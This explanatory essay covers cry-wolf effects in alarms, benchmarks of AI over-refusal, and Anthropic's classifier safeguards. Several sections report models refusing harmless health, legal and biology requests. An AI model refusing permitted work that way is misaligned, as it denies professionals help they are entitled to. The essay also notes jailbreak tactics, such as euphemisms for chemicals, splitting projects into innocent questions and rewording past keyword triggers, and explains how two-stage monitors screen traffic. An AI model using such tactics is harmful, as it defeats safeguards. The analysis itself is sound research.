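People comply with an alarm when they act on it, and rely on it when they get on with other work while it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and misses would reduce reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a system failure. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that spoke a warning, and those students knew what kind of mistakes to expect from it.

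| Aid | Its errors in 80 trials | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect | None | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. But they rarely ignored a true alarm. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% for students with a perfect aid. They seem to have been slower because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. The delay was only a little over a second, but that could be fatal in some jobs.

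The false alarms reduced reliance too. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they seem to have kept checking it, and their joystick work suffered. The misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, though they add that the false-alarm group also had the most interruptions.

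Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. That may not be true elsewhere, because misses did little harm in this experiment. The gauge was always on the screen, and students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed. Someone who reviews only the AI sessions a classifier flags never sees the ones it misses, and so can't catch them. The experiment was also small, with eight students per group, and other experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite found that false alarms reduced only compliance.

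### Air traffic controllers

Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers in the gauge experiment, later looked for a cry-wolf effect among professionals. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records surrounding 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false.

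At air traffic control facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late to it, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers were already watching the radar and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was mainly a backup.

Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, and 47% is a low share of false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West Africa were false. The good results at 47% are little reassurance about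 how people respond when almost every alert is false.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service calls this share the false alarm ratio. It equals one minus the positive predictive value and differs from the false positive rate.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false tornado warnings lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for tornado strength and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how they measured the ratio.

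Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse, and that only better forecasting would help. Forecasters have since raised the threshold for issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. If Simmons and Sutter's estimate still holds, the change should have made little difference to the number of deaths.

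Casualty records don't show what people did when they were warned. Places with many false alarms might have more deaths for some other reason that the adjustments missed, such as weaker houses. Researchers can use surveys to ask people how they responded to warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. Yet the county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and it is hard to see how false alarms could put people off without their noticing them. Perhaps the survey question measured their impressions badly, since they had very different ideas of what a false alarm was. Some counted a tornado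 that changed direction as a near miss, and others thought a false alarm meant that someone had set off the siren by accident. Alternatively, the ratio may reflect some other difference between counties that affects how people respond.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false tornado warnings made people less likely to act on warnings. It used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false over the previous five years, but respondents' average estimate was 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the real rate, and the real rate did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

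The surveys were unlikely to detect a cry-wolf effect because nearly all the counties had high false-alarm ratios. About 30% of respondents lived in a county where every warning had been false. If the effect sets in once most alarms are false, as the laboratory results suggest, it might have been present in almost every county, and comparing them would not reveal it. The researchers also relied on people's memories of what they had done, and "action" could mean as little as collecting supplies.

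Answers about future warnings were mixed. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 38% said they would second-guess it, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. These groups must overlap, as someone can take a warning seriously and still want to check it before acting.

### Security analysts

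Analysts in security operations centres sort through alarms about possible cyberattacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 2 disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them.

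That 99% is one person's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of what analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", where the detector correctly detects what it was designed to detect but there is an innocent explanation. One tool, for example, raises an alarm whenever it detects an outdated version of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. In another case, a customer sells a product called a drop table, and "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Each sale sets off a database attack alarm, and the analysts can't turn the rule off because they need it to detect real attacks.

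A benign trigger is still a false alarm in that nobody was doing anything harmful, but it may damage trust less. An analyst who sees why the alarm went off can conclude that the detector works and add an exception for that customer. This might explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues didn't consider false positives a major problem.

Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks report alarms to their customers even when they doubt them. They told Alahmadi and colleagues that they reported a lot because they worried about looking incompetent or being fined. This protects the analysts, but the customers then have to deal with the false alarms.

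The best-known failure in this field is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system found the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off the system's ability to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say switching off automatic responses is common, because most centres have seen too many false alarms to let a tool act by itself. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical, but don't claim to know that false alarms caused the inaction.

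The interviews recorded what analysts think of their alarms but did not measure how well they sort them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this by giving 12 analysts at a European centre six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

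This is partly good news for anyone who depends on human reviewers, since the analysts had not stopped paying attention to alarms in general. But the experiment included only 72 decisions, and people who know researchers are testing them probably look more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. The poor explanations are also a concern, because an analyst who dismisses an alarm for the wrong reason may dismiss a real attack that looks similar, and can't tell the engineers how to fix the rule.

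### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that people respond better to alarms they can check for themselves. Manzey and colleagues varied whether people could do this, and the cry-wolf effect shrank when they could. The explanation also fits the results from the air traffic controllers, who could see the aircraft on radar, and the students with the gauge, who responded late but rarely ignored a true alarm. AI companies could apply this by showing reviewers the passage that triggered a flag, with enough of the conversation to judge it, and giving them time to read it.

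Checking is less useful when the danger moves fast. An evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it went off again, she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. She added that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

The effort of responding probably matters too, though these studies provide less evidence about it. A controller can respond to an alert by glancing at a screen and perhaps giving an instruction. Someone in a mobile home who gets a tornado warning should leave and find sturdier shelter, possibly at night and with children. People would probably lose patience sooner with false alarms that require that much effort. Lim and colleagues found that mobile-home residents were about as likely as others to say they had acted, but collecting supplies counted as acting, so this doesn't show how many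 left.

People may also forgive a false alarm if they can see a good reason for it, such as a benign trigger. A violent storm may also be a good reason for a tornado warning, because the danger was obviously real even if no tornado came. Respondents told Lim and colleagues that they felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. People have no such reason to forgive a siren that goes off on a clear day because of a technical fault.

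Finally, a warning can state how likely the danger is. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. The experiment had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect (InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*). According to Lim and colleagues, lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Including a probability in the forecast worked better.

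A forecast of a 30% chance of ice isn't wrong if the roads stay clear, but someone who hears only "salt the roads" will count every mild night as a mistake. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments on tornado warnings. People who saw probabilities understood the risk better and trusted the warnings more than people who saw only the outline of the warned area, although colour-coding the probabilities caused several misunderstandings.

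An AI monitor could likewise show its reviewers that about 7% of flags like the current one turn out to be real. That figure would have to come from past reviews, not directly from the classifier's score. Showing it might also backfire, since reviewers who match their effort to the odds could skip most of the queue. They would also need to know how bad a miss could be.

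## Measuring over-refusal with test prompts

Reviewers can check an alarm before acting on it, but a refusal takes effect immediately, and usually nobody at the company looks at it. Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models harmless requests and counting how many they decline.

### How an over-refusal benchmark works

Benchmarks measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful, because a model has no reason to refuse most everyday requests, such as one for a pancake recipe. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example "How to kill a python process". A programmer who asks this wants to stop a running Python program, but a model that reacts to the words "kill" and "python" may refuse to help.

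A benchmark also needs harmful requests on similar subjects, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Finally, a person, another language model or a search for typical refusal phrases identifies which replies are refusals.

Paul Röttger and colleagues published the first dedicated over-refusal benchmark, XSTest, in 2023. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, in ten categories, and added 200 unsafe prompts that look similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which collects the answers of 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated. This usually means that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart.

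*OR-Bench* (2024) generated its prompts automatically, which allowed it to include 80,000 harmless ones. It also has a harder subset of 1,000 harmless prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such link among 72 models given instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful ones. Both results can be right if the models in OR-Bench differed mainly in their refusal thresholds, while those in the robot study differed more in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

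### Youden's J

An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, does:

$$J = \text{refusal rate on harmful prompts} - \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}$$

J is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses all of them, none of them or a random half. A negative J means that the model refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

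Suppose two models each get 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 50% | 0.10 |

The two models refuse equally often, but Model B is only slightly better than a coin toss.

J gives the same weight to a percentage point of either error, which amounts to counting a miss as much worse than a false alarm when harm is rare. In the worked example, where harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, J ranks safeguards correctly only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. J gives misses too little weight for someone who thinks a miss is a million times as bad, and far too much for someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad.

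### Biology prompts that differ only in their target

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used J in *RefusalBench* to argue that raw refusal rates rank models wrongly. Their 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group request the same protein-design task, each with a different target, so a difference in refusals should reflect the target and not the task. (An unrelated benchmark by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, also called *RefusalBench*, tests whether models decline to answer from flawed source documents.)

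One group, for example, contains requests for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is EGFR, a human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version, it is a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models. For nearly all models, a panel of three other language models classified the replies by majority vote.

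In a separate set of 15 prompts, the user asks for help with openly harmful aims and mentions no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows six of the models. The first J compares dual-use prompts with benign ones, and the second compares the 15 openly harmful prompts with the same benign ones.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
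|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models but barely distinguished between human proteins and regulated toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

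The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is the clearest case of added caution that brought no gain on the test. Version 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts most of the time, and 21 of those were about human proteins. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, which may be too strong. The benchmark contains no disguised attacks, so it would not show the benefit if Anthropic made the safeguard stricter to stop them. The live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% on benign prompts, a partial recovery, though two of the three graders had changed by then.

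These numbers measure a whole service, not just its model. A content filter produced all of Anthropic's refusals of the 15 openly harmful prompts. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which suggests that the service used a few standard messages.

The two J columns differ most for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ranks eighth of 19 on one and second on the other. It refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones. The low dual-use rate is a failure only if a model should refuse to help design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be the basis of an antidote, and the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first J because the distinction is harder to make, but their leaderboard uses the second. The second seems better suited to a laboratory that works on treatments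 for dangerous infections.

### Scores that give refusals more weight

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. The index combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

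A simple average with equal weights would be $(1+J)/2$, so it would rank models as J does. Extra weight on refusals can reverse the order. In the biology results, Grok 4.20 has a J of 0.79, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 100% of the dual-use prompts and 32.3% of the benign ones, has a J of 0.68. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score higher, at 89 points to 87. Doubling the weight on refusals also doubles the number of false alarms that it implies are as bad as one miss, to about 20,000 at the worked example's base rate.

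Artificial Analysis has a reasonable case for favouring refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. A miss is therefore more serious than usual. The same weights would suit a vaccine laboratory badly, because much of its work looks dangerous but has a good purpose.

A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100 on the two-thirds average, the same as a model that refused half of the harmful requests and answered every harmless one. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that take audio input, avoids this by using the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is zero if either rate is zero.

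For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs downloadable models without any safety classifier, which matters when comparing companies. These conditions fairly represent what a determined attacker would face, but a business that adds its own classifier to a downloadable model would have different rates of both errors.

### Doctors, lawyers and network defenders

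Several benchmarks cover fields in which people have to ask about dangerous subjects for their work. The largest is Zhang, Huang and colleagues' *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026), which has 31,920 harmless health prompts close to the line between acceptable and harmful, in seven categories such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models and found that those with the strongest emphasis on safety often refused up to 80% of the prompts labelled "Hard". Large models such as GPT-5 refused more than some smaller ones, so greater ability alone didn't solve the problem. Models built for medicine often sacrificed safety to be more useful.

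Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that models refused more often when the prompt explained who the user was. They tested four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They took 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts from each of five categories, including violence and illegal activity, and tried each prompt alone and after a statement such as "I am a defense lawyer".

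Claiming a legal role made refusals 2 to 20 times as common. The increase was statistically significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts to begin with, and its refusal rate hardly changed. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often when the prompt claimed to come from a lawyer than when it told them to ignore the usual content restrictions, a well-known attack.

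The effect also depended on language. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Apertus' average refusal rate rose from about 2% to 25% in French but only from 2% to 4% in German. Kucherenko and colleagues checked the German replies by hand to make sure they were not refusals in unfamiliar wording.

They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the supreme-court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus also refused more with the claim, mainly in French, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without it. A court could therefore avoid the effect by choosing a different model.

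*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in cybersecurity, using 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. According to Kucherenko and colleagues, stating that the work was authorised increased refusals in that study too.

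A model can't verify that someone is a lawyer, and attackers can lie, so it would make sense for the claim to have no effect. These models instead act as if such claims were more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones. That could be true of their training data, if it contains many attackers posing as professionals and few real professionals who mention their profession. Kucherenko and colleagues do not identify the cause, and suggest only that the prompts were already close to being refused and the claim was enough to trigger a refusal.

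Larger commercial services may behave differently. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four other sets of background instructions, including one that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work and one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four sets. Explaining the purpose of the work to these two models therefore did little to help an honest researcher or an attacker who invented a purpose.

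### Why training causes over-refusal

Companies commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Lu and colleagues reproduced this on a small scale, training three models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As training went on, the two larger models refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. They ended up refusing more than 90% of the harmful prompts and more than 20% of the harmless ones.

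Their explanation starts from how training on one prompt affects another. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, the chance that it refuses some other prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to how similar the model finds the two:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures how much adjusting the model for $x$ also changes its output for $x'$. Lu and colleagues calculated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and stayed high during training. The model learned to refuse both kinds of prompt without learning to tell them apart. Early in training, it had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, although this later fell.

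To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues adjusted the model before safety training so that its internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes moved further apart. The model refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of the safety gains. One of their five tests, XSTest, included 250 safe prompts that they had already used to make the adjustment, so the results on the other four are better evidence.

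The wording of refusals matters as well as the wording of requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" encourage a model to connect refusal with superficial words. They split the refusals in 256 safety examples into the stock phrase and the reason, and trained copies of the same model on different versions of these responses, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

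| Responses used in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason, with stock phrase at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock phrase raised the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 39% to 71%. Moving the phrase to the end gave about two-thirds of that gain. A reason that named the action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than one that referred only to "this kind of behavior", presumably because naming the action forced the model to learn what was wrong with the request.

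The change did raise the share of harmful prompts answered from 2% to 6% on the test in the table. The share stayed at 2% on a second test, and on four tests that included disguised attacks it averaged 20% without the stock phrase and 21% with it. J, measured on the two tests in the table, rose from 0.37 to 0.65, so the change mostly improved the detector rather than just raising its threshold. A company that worries only about misses could still object to the 4-point rise in harmful prompts answered. Three other small models showed the same pattern, but commercial developers use much more safety data and other training methods, so their gain could be smaller.

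*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) likewise traces over-refusal to verbal cues that models pick up in safety training. Relying on such cues can also cause models to miss real threats. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that resembled real research but concealed a threat. LatchBio's summary of the results, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, reports that the agents refused many of the routine tasks and failed to recognise many of the threats, because refusals depended on the surface wording of a request. Careful rewording would get a dangerous task through, while an innocent scientist who used the field's normal vocabulary would be refused.

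Weidener and colleagues' benign prompts all concern human proteins, and the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This could mean that Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result, and not only to keywords. But nobody reworded the prompts to check, so the word "enzyme" could still explain part of the difference.

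### Disagreements between graders

The simplest graders look for stock phrases. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals and ignores the rest, so a model that apologises and then answers in full counts as refusing. By this method, Mistral-7B refused only 1.33% of 913 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. Such a grader would miss refusals from Kim and Kim's best models, which turn down a harmful request by explaining the danger, without any stock phrase. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge instead.

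Phrase matching works better when the replies are clear-cut. Weidener and colleagues used it for their 15 openly harmful prompts. They also compared it with their panel of language models on 150 other replies, and the two methods gave the same result on 97.3%. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed.

Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In a follow-up test by Weidener and colleagues, one judge marked 58% of the replies it evaluated as non-responsive, though many were long technical answers. The researchers noticed and stopped counting that label as a refusal for that test.

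Graders also have to decide whether partial answers count as refusals. Across all of Weidener and colleagues' results, the refusal rate was 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% if partial answers and non-responses counted as well. They define the headline rate in their methods section as direct refusals plus non-responses, but in their results they use direct plus indirect refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the rate is 31% under the definition in the methods section and 42% under the one used in the results.

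OR-Bench counts an indirect refusal as a refusal, although it also calls refusal "a false binary". *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that can see images, points out that this groups refusals with replies that decline only the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Researchers call such replies safe completion, and Health-ORSC-Bench scores them as a separate outcome. If someone asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine, for example, a model might leave out the number but explain the warning signs and when to call an ambulance. A grader with only two labels has to mislabel that reply as either a failure to help or full compliance.

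### Disputed labels and unusual prompts

Some prompts that a benchmark labels harmless are open to dispute. Yang and colleagues combined harmful-sounding speech with background sounds meant to make it innocent, such as the noise of a kitchen or a sports match. Three people checked each recording in a 10% sample, and at least two of them judged it harmless in context in 95.3% of cases. The lowest over-refusal rate among the 12 models was 17.8%. If the sample is typical and that model refused all of the other 4.7%, about a quarter of its apparent errors could be defensible.

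Yang and colleagues checked the labels mainly by having several language models vote, partly because people disagree about what is harmful. A vote reduces the influence of any one company's model, but the models could all make the same mistakes. Weidener and colleagues used fixed rules based on official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. Such rules are consistent, but they can't show whether a refusal was right, and the researchers say independent experts would need to judge the borderline prompts.

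In dual-use fields, whether a prompt should be labeled harmless or harmful may depend on who is asking. The same question about how an attacker could get into a network is harmless from the person who runs the network and harmful from someone planning to break in. A benchmark can specify the user's role, but a model in real use can't verify it. The model has to decide under uncertainty, and refusing may be right or wrong on average even if the benchmark counts every refusal as an error.

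The choice of prompts has a large effect on the measured over-refusal rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used models' internal representations to pick harmless prompts close to the point where the models start to refuse. Every model family it tested refused these prompts significantly more often, on average, than prompts from the wider OR-Bench pool.

For this reason, a benchmark can't show how often a service refuses its real users. Measuring that requires data from actual traffic. If one real request in 1,000 resembled the hard health prompts and a model refused 80% of them, those refusals would add only 0.08 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Most users would never notice, but the refusals would fall mostly on a few people, such as a nurse on a poisons helpline, who could spend much of the working day asking questions like these.

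## What refusal safeguards block in real use

Only the company that runs a service can count how many real requests its safeguards block. Anthropic has published several such counts, but they measure different things.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are based on a constitution, a written list of rules about which content is allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these.

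The first prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field.

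The researchers then wrote many more rules about harmless content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The improved version, with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also let through a smaller share of the attacks saved from the earlier contest than the prototype did. So most of the prototype's refusals apparently added no protection, although nobody had designed attacks specifically against the new version.

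The better-known rise of 0.38 percentage points comes from another version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, this rise was not statistically significant, so the true rise could have been close to zero or much larger. The increase was bigger for harmless chemistry questions.

| Figure | System | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2025 prototype | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
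| 1.74% | Improved version, all four weapon types | False positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| 0.38 points | Improved version, chemical weapons only | Rise in refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| 0.073% | Previous generation, as rebuilt for the 2026 comparison | Share of production queries refused |
| 0.05% | January 2026 version | Share of production queries flagged in a month |

### How two-stage screening works

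The January 2026 version screens traffic in two stages. Out of every million exchanges between a user and the model, it deals with them roughly like this:

1. A linear probe scores all 1,000,000 while the model is writing its answers. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
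2. About 945,000 exchanges score below a low threshold, and the system leaves them alone.
3. The other 55,000 go to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. This happens to about 500.

The second stage therefore clears about 99% of the exchanges the probe flags. If the system blocked everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 5.5% of exchanges, 110 times as many as it does. The two-stage design also saves money, because the expensive classifier runs on only about one exchange in 18. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

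The system can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses, because the second stage checks only what the probe flags. If the probe caught 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would catch 94% overall. The probe's threshold for flagging an exchange therefore has to be low. A low threshold is practical because a false alarm at that stage uses little computing time and the user never notices.

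The second classifier is also a better detector than the older ones, which read requests and answers separately. In one attack, people had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless without the request.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the previous generation's, which was 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system and measured it on production traffic. Anthropic describes the reduction as 87%, which overstates the improvement because it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages are its lower compute use and its resistance to attack. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and one in 198,000 attempts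 against the final system, though one vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate.

The 0.05% figure is based on a month of data from a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. This is an easy and safe way to estimate how many people a new threshold would block before it blocks anyone.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said in June 2026 that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In biology and chemistry, they triggered on most requests of any kind.

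Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, despite having no training for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver genes, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

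A narrow filter is also easier to get around. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and some ordinary research looks dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. If an attacker splits a project into innocent-looking questions, a classifier that blocks the whole subject will stop more of those questions than one that blocks only obvious weapons questions.

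Anthropic also argues that its choice was between launching the model with a crude biology filter and keeping it from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better one. Compared with a delay, the crude filter did little harm to biologists, because they would have been using an older model in either case, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. The biologists' complaint makes more sense if the crude filter is compared with a third option, launching with a narrower filter. Whether that would have been better depends on how much extra help attackers would have got before the better filter was ready, which outsiders can't easily estimate.

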